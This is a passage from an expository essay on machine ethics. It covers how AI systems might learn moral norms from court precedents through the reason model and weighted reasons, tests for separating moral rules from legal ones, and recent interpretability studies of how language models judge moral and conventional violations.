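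Schramowski and colleagues showed how easily this happens with ordinary text. They gave the sentence encoder questions such as "Was the plumber here today?" and compared the answers "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". The encoder favoured "she" for nurses, receptionists and waitresses, and "he" for plumbers, presidents and philosophers. It had learned these associations from sources such as news pages, online forums and Wikipedia.

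The same thing could happen with court opinions. If judges in some period regularly described female witnesses as emotional and male witnesses as mistaken, a model trained on their opinions would probably absorb the association, even if no judgment depended on it. A designer who checked only the holdings would miss it. Leaving out old opinions would remove some of this language, but it would also remove *Riggs*, which a New York court was still relying on 125 years later.

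## Inferring the weight of reasons from precedents

Suppose a woman promises to drive her neighbour to the airport, but that morning her father has a heart attack and she takes him to hospital instead. The neighbour misses his flight, loses the fare and sues her. If a court excuses her because of the emergency, its decision shows that, in the court's view, an emergency like hers outweighs a promise. Nay's positive and negative labels cannot record this kind of comparison. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have a method for extracting such comparisons from past decisions and applying them to new cases.

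### The reason model

The method describes every case by its factors. A factor is a feature of a case that counts in favour of one side. HYPO and CATO, two early programs for disputes about trade secrets, already represented cases in this way. The philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon then developed the reason model, an account of how decided cases limit later ones. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, sets out its definitions. A case has three parts:

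- the facts, X, which are the set of factors present
- a rule, U → s, in which U is the reason the court gave for its decision, made up of one or more factors that were present and favour side s
- the outcome, s, which is the side that won

The rule means that U is a reason to decide for s, but a stronger reason might outweigh U in another case.

Each case then gives a priority ordering over reasons. Write W < V for "V outweighs W". If a court decided the facts X for side s because of U, then

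If W is a set of the losing side's factors contained in X, and V is a set of the winning side's factors that contains U, then W < V.

So the court's reason outweighs all the factors present for the losing side, separately or together. Adding more factors that favor the winner can't weaken that reason.

A later court may decide a new case for one side on the basis of a given reason only if the decision would not contradict the ordering from earlier cases. If every reason available to that side would produce a contradiction, the court has to decide for the other side. A collection of cases, or case base, is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons W and V, it contains both W < V and V < W.

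### A broken promise

The woman's case has three factors. The emergency (e) counts in her favour. The promise (p) and the money her neighbour lost by relying on it (l) count against her. The court excused her because of e, so the ordering includes:

{p} < {e}, {l} < {e} and {p, l} < {e}

Now suppose a man breaks a promise because of the same kind of emergency, but nobody loses any money. The facts are {e, p}. If a court blamed him, its reason would have to be the broken promise, the only factor against him, so the decision would imply {e} < {p}. This contradicts {p} < {e} from the woman's case. The court must therefore excuse him, which makes sense because he has the same excuse as she had and less counts against him.

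If he had also put his promise in writing (w), the facts would be {e, p, w}. A court could excuse him because of the emergency, which would add {p, w} < {e} to the ordering. It could instead blame him because of the promise and the writing, which would add {e} < {p, w}. Neither decision would contradict the woman's case, because she had put nothing in writing, so the earlier court never weighed a written promise against an emergency.

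The precedent still restricts the reasons the court can give. The court can't blame him for the promise alone, because that would again imply {e} < {p}. Its decision will also restrict later courts. If it blames him for breaking a written promise, a later court must also blame someone who had the same emergency, broke the same kind of written promise and also caused a loss.

The reason a court gives affects which later cases its decision controls. Suppose the woman had also phoned her neighbour to warn him. If the court excused her because of the emergency alone, later courts must excuse people in her position who did not phone. If it relied on both the emergency and the phone call, later courts can decide either way about someone who did not phone.

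If the court gave no reason, a learner can apply the decision only to new cases that contain every factor that favoured the winner in the original case and no additional factor against her. This is Horty's result model, which *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adapts to define when one case is relevant to another. A jury's verdict without reasons would support only these limited inferences, so a designer who keeps the results and discards the opinions loses information about how much each factor weighed.

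### The same calculation with a permit

The second dispute involves a missing permit instead of a promise. A chemist finds a tank of waste leaking and disposes of the waste at once, without the legally required permit. A competitor that waited for its own permit loses a contract to her firm. A court excuses her because of the emergency. The table compares the two disputes.

| Symbol or case | Promise | Permit |
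|---|---|---|
| e | There was an emergency. | There was an emergency. |
| p | She made a promise. | No permit was held. |
| l | Her neighbour lost money. | A competitor lost money. |
| w | The promise was in writing. | The regulator had sent a written warning. |
| Decided case: {e, p, l} | Excused because of e | Excused because of e |
| New case: {e, p} | Must be excused | Must be excused |
| New case: {e, p, w} | Open | Open |

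The reason model uses only a symbol for each factor and the side that factor favours, so its calculation is the same whatever the symbols stand for. People have to supply both the symbols and the sides. The model can recover priorities among these factors, but it cannot show which of them are moral. For example, it could find that an emergency outweighs a missing permit without showing whether a missing permit matters morally.

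*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) explains a related philosophical distinction between formal and authoritative normativity. Any standard that people can meet or fall short of has formal normativity, including the rules of chess, Victorian etiquette and the law. Authoritative normativity belongs to deeper standards such as morality. The reason model would work equally well on the decisions of a chess arbiter who sometimes excuses late arrivals, so its ordering of reasons can't show whether a rule is moral.

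### Priorities and numerical weights

The reason model orders reasons without numbers, but Alcaraz and colleagues give each reason a numerical weight. In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is looking at it. They give the promise a weight of 2 and the niece's hunger a weight of 3, and they add other reasons, including that she stole a toy earlier that day. In the simplest version, an action is required if the reasons for it weigh more in total than the reasons against it.

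To learn the weights, the program starts from cases in which the morally correct answer is known. It uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that come closest to reproducing the known answers, and varies them over many rounds. The learned weights then determine an answer in every new case, including those the reason model leaves open.

Many different weights can fit the same decisions. If the promise weighs 2 and the neighbour's loss weighs 1, the woman's case comes out correctly whether her emergency weighs 4 or 40. But if a written undertaking adds 3, the reasons against the man who put his promise in writing total 5, so he would be blamed if the emergency weighed 4 and excused if it weighed 40. With few cases, the program's answer could depend on which of these weights it found. Under the reason model, the precedents don't settle the matter, which is more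 accurate but less convenient for a robot that has to act.

Numerical weights have an advantage when considerations interact. Alcaraz and colleagues allow for facts that aren't reasons but change the weight of reasons. An "undercutter" reduces a reason's weight to zero, as when someone made a promise only because of a threat. An "attenuator" weakens a reason and an "amplifier" strengthens it. In the basic reason model, each factor always favours the same side, and more factors for a side never hurt it. That isn't always true of moral reasons. A phone call to warn the neighbour usually counts in favour of the person who broke the promise, but it might also suggest that she had time to keep it.

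Some philosophers go further and hold that a fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and a reason against it in another. For example, the fact that someone will enjoy an outing is a reason to arrange it, but the fact that someone will enjoy watching a humiliation seems to be a reason not to arrange one. On this view, a designer would have to describe factors carefully, perhaps separating innocent from cruel enjoyment before the machine started learning.

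### Machine ethics case by case

Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use the reason model to give machines norms the way common-law courts develop the law. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues summarise the proposal in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report on a 2023 seminar. People would build up a body of norms one decision at a time. Different people could make the decisions, and each decision would respond to particular circumstances.

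They suggest a robot childminder as an application. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023), an announcement of a talk on the subject, also describes this as a possible application and mentions open questions and work in progress. In an invented example, a boy asks the robot for a biscuit shortly before dinner. The robot has no relevant precedent, so it messages his mother, who allows it because he missed lunch. The next day he has missed lunch again, but dinner is still hours away. The only reason against the biscuit no longer applies, so the robot can give him one without asking. If he has also been sick that morning, the precedent doesn't settle the case and the robot should ask again.

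The parents never have to write down a complete set of rules or agree on a moral theory, and the robot can explain what it did by citing one of their decisions. This addresses a common complaint, which Alcaraz and colleagues mention, that nobody can tell what norms a system has learned from examples. In the terms used earlier, the proposal is a hybrid. The examples come from people, as in bottom-up learning, but the machine stores what it learns as explicit priorities that a person can read and correct.

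The childminder would use the method of the common law, but its precedents would be the parents' decisions. Its norms would therefore be evidence of one family's values, not a society's. The proposal also assumes that the parents have the authority to decide. In most public settings, it is less obvious whose decisions should go into the case base.

A related project, AXAIS, works from written law. According to WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, Horty leads it with Agata Ciabattoni, a logician, and Cristinel Mateis, an AI researcher. They plan to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that machines can use and explain. They also want to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as lawyers do from cases.

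Traffic codes are a good test of whether a machine can apply norms, but many of their rules only coordinate behaviour, and the codes also depend on unstated norms. At the same 2023 seminar, as Ciabattoni and colleagues report, Louise Dennis described her group's formal version of the UK Highway Code. It includes instructions such as "be considerate to other road users", which are of little use to a machine that doesn't already know what people consider inconsiderate. It also allows some things that ordinary norms don't, such as driving without headlights at night in well-lit areas.

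### When precedents conflict

Decisions made by several people will sometimes contradict one another. The original reason model cannot handle this because it requires the case base to be consistent before a new case arrives. Without that requirement, a single contradiction would leave no permissible decision in any later case, however unrelated.

Canavotto studies a remedy suggested by Horty. Courts need not keep the case base consistent, but they must not introduce any new inconsistency. Suppose that after the woman's case, another court faces the facts {e, p} and wrongly blames the person because of the promise. The case base now contains both {p} < {e} and {e} < {p}. If the same facts arise again, a court may decide either way, because either decision would repeat an existing conflict. That seems right, since the precedents conflict on those facts.

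The conflicting cases still constrain some later decisions. Suppose the next person has the same emergency and had made a promise, but also phoned to give warning (n), which counts in his favour. To blame him, a court would have to hold {e, n} < {p}. The woman's case implies the opposite, because if an emergency alone outweighs a promise, an emergency with a warning does too. The court that got it wrong never considered a warning, so its decision doesn't contradict the woman's case on this point. Blaming him would create a new inconsistency, so the court must excuse him.

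Canavotto proves that this rule always permits at least one decision, whatever conflicts the case base contains. A machine that followed it would therefore never have two contradictory obligations from its precedents. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but a shortcut makes checking whether a decision is permissible practical. Canavotto's method compares the new decision with past cases instead. For 1,000 past cases, half decided for each side, it would need at most 1,500 comparisons.

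This approach treats all courts as equal, but real courts differ in rank. Di Florio and colleagues add each court's place in the hierarchy and the date of each decision. They concentrate on common-law systems, where a precedent can lose its force in two ways. A higher court, or under certain conditions the same court, can overrule it. A precedent can also lose its force if it was decided *per incuriam*, meaning the court overlooked a precedent it should have followed.

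Determining whether a decision was per incuriam can take some work. The court that set the ignored precedent may itself have ignored an earlier one, so the later court might have been right to disregard it. Di Florio and colleagues therefore trace the chain of binding precedents back from each case. A court can disregard its own per incuriam decisions, but a lower court is still bound by those of a higher court.

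If binding precedents still conflict, the new court should follow the most recent decision of the highest court. In an example modelled on the English civil courts, a High Court judge has two relevant but conflicting decisions from the Court of Appeal, the older of which was per incuriam. She can't ignore the older decision for that reason, because the Court of Appeal ranks above the High Court, but she follows the other one because it is more recent. This principle gives a single answer as long as the relevant decisions can be ordered in time. It can fail if the same court decides two conflicting cases on the same day, or in the same week, before anyone has published the reasons.

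These rules are about authority, so a machine looking for evidence of moral judgment has less reason to use them. Suppose forty county court judges have excused people who broke promises in emergencies, and the Supreme Court then blames someone who did the same. A machine that has to obey the law should follow the Supreme Court, but one that is trying to learn what judges think should count all forty-one decisions, and might reasonably conclude that the Supreme Court's view is unusual. Overruled cases are also useful for this purpose, because they show what earlier judges thought.

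The date of a decision is more useful as evidence than the rank of the court that made it. Di Florio and colleagues note that courts may change their approach to a precedent because of political, economic or social changes. If so, recent decisions, like recent statutes, are probably a better guide to current opinion than older ones. A court's rank determines whose decisions it may correct, but judges on a higher court don't necessarily weigh promises more wisely than anyone else.

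### Combining principles with cases

The reason model starts from cases, while some AI companies start from principles, as in the written constitutions mentioned earlier. Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar, argues that each approach needs the other.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) begins with H. L. A. Hart's well-known example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, or an army truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because the definitions contain words that need interpreting too. Hart thought that every such rule has a settled core and a disputed fringe. Each decision at the fringe gives later judges another point of reference, and over time the cases fill in the rule's meaning.

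Caputo thinks a principle in an AI company's constitution has the same problem. A model told to do what is "good for humanity" has to interpret the phrase using whatever it learned in its original training. He discusses Anthropic's Collective Constitution, for which members of the public proposed and voted on principles. Voting makes the process more democratic, but people can agree on an attractive phrase without agreeing on what it requires. And the majority's choice goes into the model even if a large minority objected.

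He takes a partial answer to the second problem from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can often agree on a decision even when they disagree about the reasons for it. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". A religious believer and a utilitarian might both excuse the woman who took her father to hospital, the believer because of a duty to honour one's parents and the utilitarian because a life is worth more than an air fare.

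Caputo's proposal would work roughly as follows. A person picks a principle she might support, such as fairness. A language model generates examples of how the principle could apply in different situations, and she marks the ones that fit her understanding of it. Researchers then compare her decisions with those of people who chose other principles. Where the decisions match, a model could learn them as points of agreement.

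This would fit imperfectly with the reason model, which learns most when a decision comes with a shared reason. People can agree on a decision more easily if they don't have to agree on the reason, but their agreement then extends to fewer new cases. If they agree that the woman should be excused but disagree about why, a careful learner should use only the weaker inferences of the result model. It could still excuse the man whose broken promise harmed nobody. But if the woman had phoned to give warning, it could not infer whether to excuse someone who hadn't.

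Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) develops the comparison between judges and AI models. Both extend past patterns to new situations, judges from precedent and models from training data. But several rules may fit the past equally well, and then a judge has to choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo therefore draws on Dworkin's account of principles as well as on Sunstein. For the man with the written undertaking, for example, the precedents allow either result, so a court needs some view about written promises to decide his case. A principle about keeping one's word would be too vague to settle the woman's case by itself, but it could help with his.

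Caputo admits that the proposal needs a lot of work. A language model asked for examples is likely to produce ordinary ones near the core of a word's meaning, but difficult ones at the fringe would be more informative. Some disputes are really about values, and people would carry those disagreements into the examples. Someone would also have to decide which decisions count as precedents and how much weight each should have, and most people have weaker intuitions about that than about fairness. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* reports no experiment, so it is still unknown whether the method would make a model's behaviour more acceptable to people with different values.

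The cases in Caputo's proposal would come from participants rather than courts. Like the childminder and the case collections judged by panels, the proposal uses the method of the common law but not the legal record.

### Who chooses the factors?

In all these methods, someone has to decide which features of a case matter. The woman's case had thousands, including the day of the week, the colour of her car and her neighbour's flight to Lisbon. The worked example kept only the emergency, the promise and the loss. That choice seems obvious to people because they already know a good deal about the morality of promises.

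This knowledge usually comes from experts, as it did in GenEth, an older system that learned from ethical dilemmas. As Alcaraz and colleagues describe it, experts in a field first identified the ethically relevant features of its cases, then said which action was right in each dilemma. The program then inferred general principles about the features' relative importance from these judgments.

Choosing how broadly to describe a factor is also a moral decision. If "emergency" covers a burst pipe as well as a heart attack, the woman's case requires a court to excuse a man who broke his promise because his kitchen was flooding. If it covers only threats to life, the court can decide his case either way. Courts had the same problem deciding how general the holding in the ginger beer case was. A learner has to know which similarities and differences matter, and finding the most similar precedent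 won't tell it, because a flooded kitchen is like a heart attack in being sudden but unlike it in not threatening anyone's life.

A designer also can't avoid choosing which features count by including all of them. If any new factor could distinguish a case, a court could blame the next person who breaks a promise because of an emergency, on the grounds that the promise was made on a Wednesday. Precedents would then constrain almost no later decisions. The reason model constrains later courts only because someone has ruled out differences like the day of the week.

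A version of the model with several levels can let past cases settle some of these choices. Canavotto and Horty defend such a version in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, in which basic facts support intermediate factors, which in turn bear on the main issues. Precedents could then establish what counts as an emergency, as well as what an emergency outweighs. A past decision that a flooded kitchen is not an emergency would settle the man's case without a programmer defining the word. But someone still has to choose the basic facts. Bench-Capon, who helped develop the original model, also argues that intermediate factors have no role in how precedents constrain later decisions.

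A designer could also take the factors from judges' opinions, or ask a language model to extract them. Judges say which facts they relied on, so this would exclude irrelevant facts such as the car being blue. But it would include every fact that matters legally, whether or not it matters morally. "The claim was a year late" and "there was an emergency" both favour the defendant, and the reason model would work out their priorities in the same way. If a language model then selected the moral factors, the results would depend on the moral views it had absorbed in training, which is the objection Caputo raises to principles.

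The objection is right that these methods can't produce moral knowledge from cases alone, but they may need less of it to start with than they appear to. People who disagree about how much a promise weighs against an emergency will usually agree that both matter and which side each one supports. A designer who started from that agreement could learn the relative weight of the two from a court's decisions, provided the court was weighing them itself and not applying a rule that it thought was wrong.

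## Tests for separating moral rules from the rest

In the reason model, a broken promise and a missing permit led to the same calculation, so a designer who wants only the moral rules has to identify them some other way. Judges, psychologists and AI researchers have devised tests that might help, and an invented example shows how much such a test would have to do.

### A thousand acts

Suppose a designer lists 1,000 acts and looks up whether each is illegal. She also asks a panel of ordinary people whether each act would be wrong if the law did not forbid it.

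| | Panel says wrong | Panel says not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Legal | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A machine that treats "illegal" as "wrong" and "legal" as "fine" matches the panel's judgment on 120 + 620 = 740 acts, so it is 74 percent accurate. A machine that never called anything wrong would be more accurate, at 80 percent. Of the 300 acts the first machine calls wrong, the panel agrees on only 120, or 40 percent. The other 180 are acts like Rhea's disposal of waste without a permit. The machine also finds only 120 of the 200 acts the panel calls wrong, or 60 percent. The 80 it misses are acts like the bystander's failure to throw a rope.

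Collecting more legal data of the same kind would not improve these figures. With a million acts in the same proportions, the machine would classify 300,000 as wrong, and the panel would still agree on about 40 percent of them. More examples help a machine predict whether an act is illegal, but in this example it already does so perfectly. It makes mistakes because the label records whether an act is illegal, not whether people think it wrong. A second society could forbid the same 300 acts while its people think 290 of them wrong. The list of acts marked "legal" or "illegal" would be identical in both societies, so a machine given only the list could not tell which society it came from.

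The designer can find out by asking people about a sample. If she draws 100 illegal acts at random and the panel thinks 40 of them wrong, her estimate for illegal acts in general is 40 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. (That assumes the sample comes from a much larger body of illegal acts. If there were only 300, the margin would be about 8 points.) To halve the margin she would need 400 acts.

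An audit like this shows how far to distrust the label "illegal", but not which of the unaudited acts are wrong. She needs a test to sort those acts, and she can check the test against the audited ones. Even a perfect test would miss the 80 wrongs that are legal, because it sorts only acts labeled "illegal". Among those, it would keep the 120 wrongs and discard the 180 false alarms, which would raise accuracy to 92 percent.

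### Moral turpitude and guilty minds

US immigration law has a category that seems designed to separate moral rules from other rules. The Immigration Act of 1917 required the deportation of any foreigner sentenced more than once to a year or more in prison for a "crime involving moral turpitude". To apply this, officials and judges had to sort crimes by their moral character.

In *Jordan v. De George* (1951), the only question was whether conspiring to defraud the United States of taxes on distilled spirits was a crime involving moral turpitude, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The trial court ruled against De George, and the appeals court ruled for him. The Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court by six votes to three, according to Ballotpedia. Justia's summary says the Court reasoned that crimes with fraud as an ingredient have always been regarded as involving moral turpitude,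 and that the phrase is definite enough to be constitutional.

Judges could disagree because dodging a tax on whisky, like lying on Form 1040, is an old wrong committed in a way that only the law made possible. The Supreme Court focused on the old wrong rather than the way it was committed.

The appeals judges had identified a more general difficulty. An earlier court had defined moral turpitude as "anything done contrary to justice, honesty, principle or good morals", and the judges pointed out in vLex's *United States v. Jordan* that this would cover the violation of any criminal statute. Such a broad definition can't separate crimes of moral turpitude from other crimes. A narrower one has to specify which crimes are bad enough, and the Supreme Court did this by appealing to how people have always regarded fraud. The statute contains no evidence for that claim about moral opinion.

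A designer could use these rulings as moral labels, but the labels would apply to whole offences rather than individual acts. A desperate man who hides one barrel from the tax inspector and a swindler who empties pension accounts have both committed fraud, so both would get the same label. The labels would also cover only offences that came up in deportation cases. A judge who thinks deportation too harsh for a particular crime has a reason to deny that it involves turpitude, much as courts had reasons unconnected with morality for calling pollution malum prohibitum.

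Another legal test is whether the prosecution must prove that the defendant had a guilty mind, which usually means that they intended the act or knew what they were doing. Criminal law traditionally requires this proof. A woman who takes a stranger's umbrella, believing it is hers, is not a thief. Many regulatory offences drop the requirement. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court described them as offences that often injure nobody directly and merely create a danger that the law tries to reduce. So a designer might keep the offences that require a guilty mind and discard the others.

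The test is attractive because a program could do much of the work by reading statutes, but it would misclassify Rhea's case. The waste law requires *knowing* disposal, so the test would keep the offence as a moral one, even though what Rhea knowingly did was harmless. The test would also exclude sex with someone under the age of consent from the moral offences in every state where a mistake about age is no defence. Legislatures sometimes don't require a particular state of mind because it is hard to prove, or because they want people to take extra care, and either reason can apply to a serious wrong.

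The test may also be less independent than it looks, because of the circular reasoning that the dissent in *Anderson* noted. If a court dropped the intent requirement because it already considered an offence malum prohibitum, the test would only give the designer the judge's own moral classification.

### Would it be wrong if no authority forbade it?

Psychologists have a more direct method. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and others argued that even young children distinguish moral transgressions from breaches of convention. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, sets out the questionnaire that grew from this research. Participants read about a transgression, such as killing someone or a boy entering a girls' bathroom, and answer five questions:

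- Is it OK to do this?
- How bad is it, from 0 to 5?
- Why is it bad?
- If an authority said it was OK, would it be OK?
- Would it be OK in another place or at another time?

People's judgments about moral transgressions turned out to depend less on authority and to apply more generally, and people justified them differently.

To apply this to law, the designer can replace the authority with a legislature. If parliament repealed the law against assault, most people would presumably still say that beating a stranger is wrong. If it abolished the permit for stinkum, few would say that Rhea's disposal was wrong. The panel did this with the 1,000 acts. So the fourth question is a good way to collect people's moral judgments about illegal acts, but the designer can't use it to sort acts that nobody has been asked about.

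The test also gives no clear answer for rules that belong to a larger scheme. A person asked whether tax evasion would be wrong without the law has to decide how much of the law to imagine gone. If only the penalty is gone, evasion is still unfair to those who pay, but if the tax is gone too, there is nothing to evade. Driving on the wrong side of the road raises the same problem, since people may imagine that the rule is gone but everyone else still keeps right. Careful wording would help, but the designer would have to choose it separately for each kind of rule.

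The questions may also divide norms in different places. Suppose people read that an eighteenth-century navy allowed captains to flog drunken sailors. Some might say flogging was acceptable there and then, though they would condemn it today. Their answers to the last two questions would group flogging with dress codes, while their answer about how bad it is might group it with assault. Conversely, a religious believer may hold that eating a forbidden food is wrong everywhere, whatever any government says, although it injures no one. If answers often conflict like this, no single line separates moral rules from conventions, and the designer has to decide which question matters most.

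Some researchers doubt that moral norms are a separate class. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that calling a norm moral is partly a way to claim that it is very important and should take precedence over others. Both sides in a dispute over drug laws could make that claim. If this view is right, a survey would measure how much weight people give a norm, not what type of norm it is. This matters less to the designer of a machine that learns popular morality than to a psychologist with a theory of the mind. The designer mostly needs to know whether people would still condemn an act if it were legal, and she can ask that without settling what makes a norm moral.

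### Learned norms and moral axioms

Olson is concerned with machines that learn norms from other people, and he built one with the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus. The system, described in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022), reads sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus" and stores each norm as a behaviour, an optional context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a measure of how common the behaviour is. Because it stores the last two separately, the system can learn that cheating is both common and impermissible, a distinction that a machine trained only on what people do would not learn.

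The system combines different teachers' statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a piece of evidence leave part of its weight uncommitted. If one teacher's statement gives "impermissible" a weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, two teachers who agree raise the weight to 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, and ten raise it above 0.999.

Suppose a designer used convictions for missing permits to teach the machine. After ten convictions, it would be practically certain that disposing of waste without a permit is impermissible. It would be right about the law, but its record of the norm cannot represent whether the act is *morally* impermissible, so it could not learn that from any number of convictions. The calculation also treats the convictions as independent evidence, although they all come from a single decision by a legislature.

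Olson argues that any machine of this kind needs moral principles that it did not learn from its surroundings. His example of a machine without them is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and withdrew the same day, after users taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks. A machine that learns everything from data holds true moral beliefs only if it was lucky with the data, because it would have believed the opposite just as readily if the people around it had taught it that. He calls this dependence epistemic luck. A machine that learned from the results of the fugitive slave cases would be unlucky in this way.

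His remedy is a small set of very abstract moral axioms, for instance that harming others is wrong. The machine would try to trace each norm it learns back to an axiom. It could trace a ban on hitting people with bats to the axiom about harm, so the ban would count as moral knowledge. It would find no axiom behind a rule that people should wear suits to meetings, and would treat that rule as a belief about local custom.

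This is a promising way to sort legal cases because it can separate acts that fall under the same statute, which none of the legal tests can do. A machine with information about what stinkum does to people could trace Carl's dumping to the axiom about harm, but would find no such path from Rhea's safe disposal. However, the machine needs a great deal of knowledge about causes and a way to determine what counts as harm, which Olson admits is a remaining challenge. People might dispute, for example, whether a man harms someone by keeping his rope in his hand.

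He also proposes a test for machines, in which researchers would first train a machine on correctly labeled situations, then on an adversarial set with the labels reversed and some false exceptions added, such as permission to harm people in coffee shops. To pass, the machine should change its answers about conventions after the second round but keep its answers about moral transgressions. For law, the second set could come from an invented code that makes people drive on the left and permits assault. A machine trained only on law should fail, because it would accept both changes.

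Scoring the test requires someone to decide in advance which transgressions are moral. Olson anticipates a related objection, that the axioms are just the opinions of whoever wrote them into the machine. He replies that very abstract axioms depend less on any particular society's outlook. That is probably true, but an axiom that almost everyone accepts decides few cases alone. And if the machine is never allowed to revise its axioms, it will keep any that are mistaken.

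### Agreement between countries and ratings of seriousness

A designer using only law could compare legal systems. If nearly every country forbids an act, the prohibition probably reflects something people share, whereas a rule found in only one country may be a local arrangement. Nay similarly suggests looking for principles common to many legal systems. This test would correctly separate laws against murder from laws about which side of the road to drive on.

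Agreement between countries is an imperfect sign that a rule is moral, because many administrative rules are also nearly universal. Almost every country makes drivers hold a licence and travellers carry a passport. Countries also copy one another's laws. Former colonies often kept the codes of the countries that had ruled them, and governments agree by treaty to pass similar laws, for example against money laundering. If forty countries inherited one code, their agreement is little more than one piece of evidence. Agreement can also reflect who held power. For much of history, legal systems in many parts of the world permitted slavery, and a comparison made at the time would have counted that agreement in slavery's favour.

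Disagreement between countries is also a poor sign that a rule lacks moral content. Countries have different laws on abortion, blasphemy and the duty to rescue because people disagree about what is moral or how far the law should enforce it. If the aim is to learn one society's morality, discarding these rules removes much of what is distinctive about it. Comparing countries therefore seems most useful for finding a shared core that surveys have already identified, and least useful for disputed rules, where a designer most needs help.

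A designer might ask people to rate the seriousness of every offence and keep those above some score, but this would not reliably separate moral rules from the rest. The ranking experiments found wide agreement about which core crimes are worse, but people can rate an offence as serious for several reasons. They would probably rate operating a nuclear plant without a licence as more serious than lying to a friend about a missed wedding, because running the plant sounds dangerous, even though it might be perfectly safe. The lie is plainly a moral matter, but a small one. Any cut-off that excluded careless paperwork would also exclude many real but minor wrongs.

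The law may also influence the ratings, because people tend to treat a long sentence as a sign of a serious offence. If raters know that skipping a permit can bring five years in prison, they may rate it as more serious for that reason, and the designer would then be checking the law against ratings that the law had shaped. She can reduce this effect by describing the act without saying that it is a crime. Olson drops the seriousness question from his machine test because it does not measure whether a belief depends on luck.

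### Asking people to sort

The best answer to these problems may be to ask separately how bad an act is and what makes it bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a study of how AI models judge conduct. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, others in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of someone's reasoning, and the rest only in how good a thing or situation was.

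Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing what each was meant to show. They chose the better version, said how much worse the other was, and said whether anyone's conduct was being judged. If it was, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each standard. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. The median moral rating also had to fall within a set limit. Of the 227 pairs kept, moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, and pairs about other standards averaged 0.2.

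That is a very clean separation, but the phrases were written to be clear and the rule removed the ones that weren't. Criminal offences are harder to separate because most combine moral and non-moral parts. Keeping only the offences on which four of five people agreed would exclude most of the drug laws and perhaps drunk driving. A designer would do better to keep every annotator's answer and treat the disagreement as information. Liga and colleagues also had no category for legality, so a study of law would need to add a question, such as whether the act would be wrong if it were legal.

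Annotating judges' opinions is harder. For Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, three annotators trained in law and legal philosophy read 220 opinions of the US Supreme Court and answered fourteen questions about each, including whether it leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. Two annotators gave the same answer 69 percent of the time. Some of that would happen by chance, and the usual correction is

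κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.474, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41 percent agreement.

This figure suggests that expert readers often disagree about what role morality plays in an opinion, though it can't be applied directly here because the annotators were not separating illegal acts from immoral ones. If experts do often disagree, asking lay people about the act described in the case may give more reliable labels than asking lawyers whether the judge was reasoning morally. However, those labels would come from lay people's own new judgments instead of the judge's reasons.

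Zheng and colleagues found that leading language models agreed with the human annotators about as closely as the humans agreed with one another. Models cost far less than lawyers, so a designer with 100,000 offences to sort might want to use them, but the choice should depend on whether they can tell what is illegal from what is wrong.

### Do language models confuse kinds of value?

Liga and colleagues used their pairs to study attention heads in 14 small and medium-sized open models. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to the point where the model chooses the next one. The researchers copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how far the model's verdict moved. They had picked out ten heads in each model that affected moral verdicts, and they tested whether these heads mattered more for morality than for etiquette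 or prudence.

When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs involving other standards, with a ratio of 1.00 and a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter for both kinds of pair. These models therefore seem to use the same mechanism to judge moral wrongs, such as theft, and breaches of other standards, such as a rude remark.

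Yet when asked to distinguish the standards, the models chose the same one as the annotators 81 to 92 percent of the time after seeing five examples. This is a reason to ask explicitly which standard an act violates when using a model for annotation, since its answer to a general question about whether the act is wrong may reflect all of them. Adding "morally" to the question isn't enough, because many of the internal features that seemed to detect morality were mostly detecting that word.

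Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and included breaches of social norms as a comparison. The models represented the five concerns as distinct directions in their internal activity, and shifting the activity along one of these directions changed the models' answers as predicted. The two results are compatible, because a model can represent which kind of norm is at stake and still use the same internal process to reach a verdict on different kinds.

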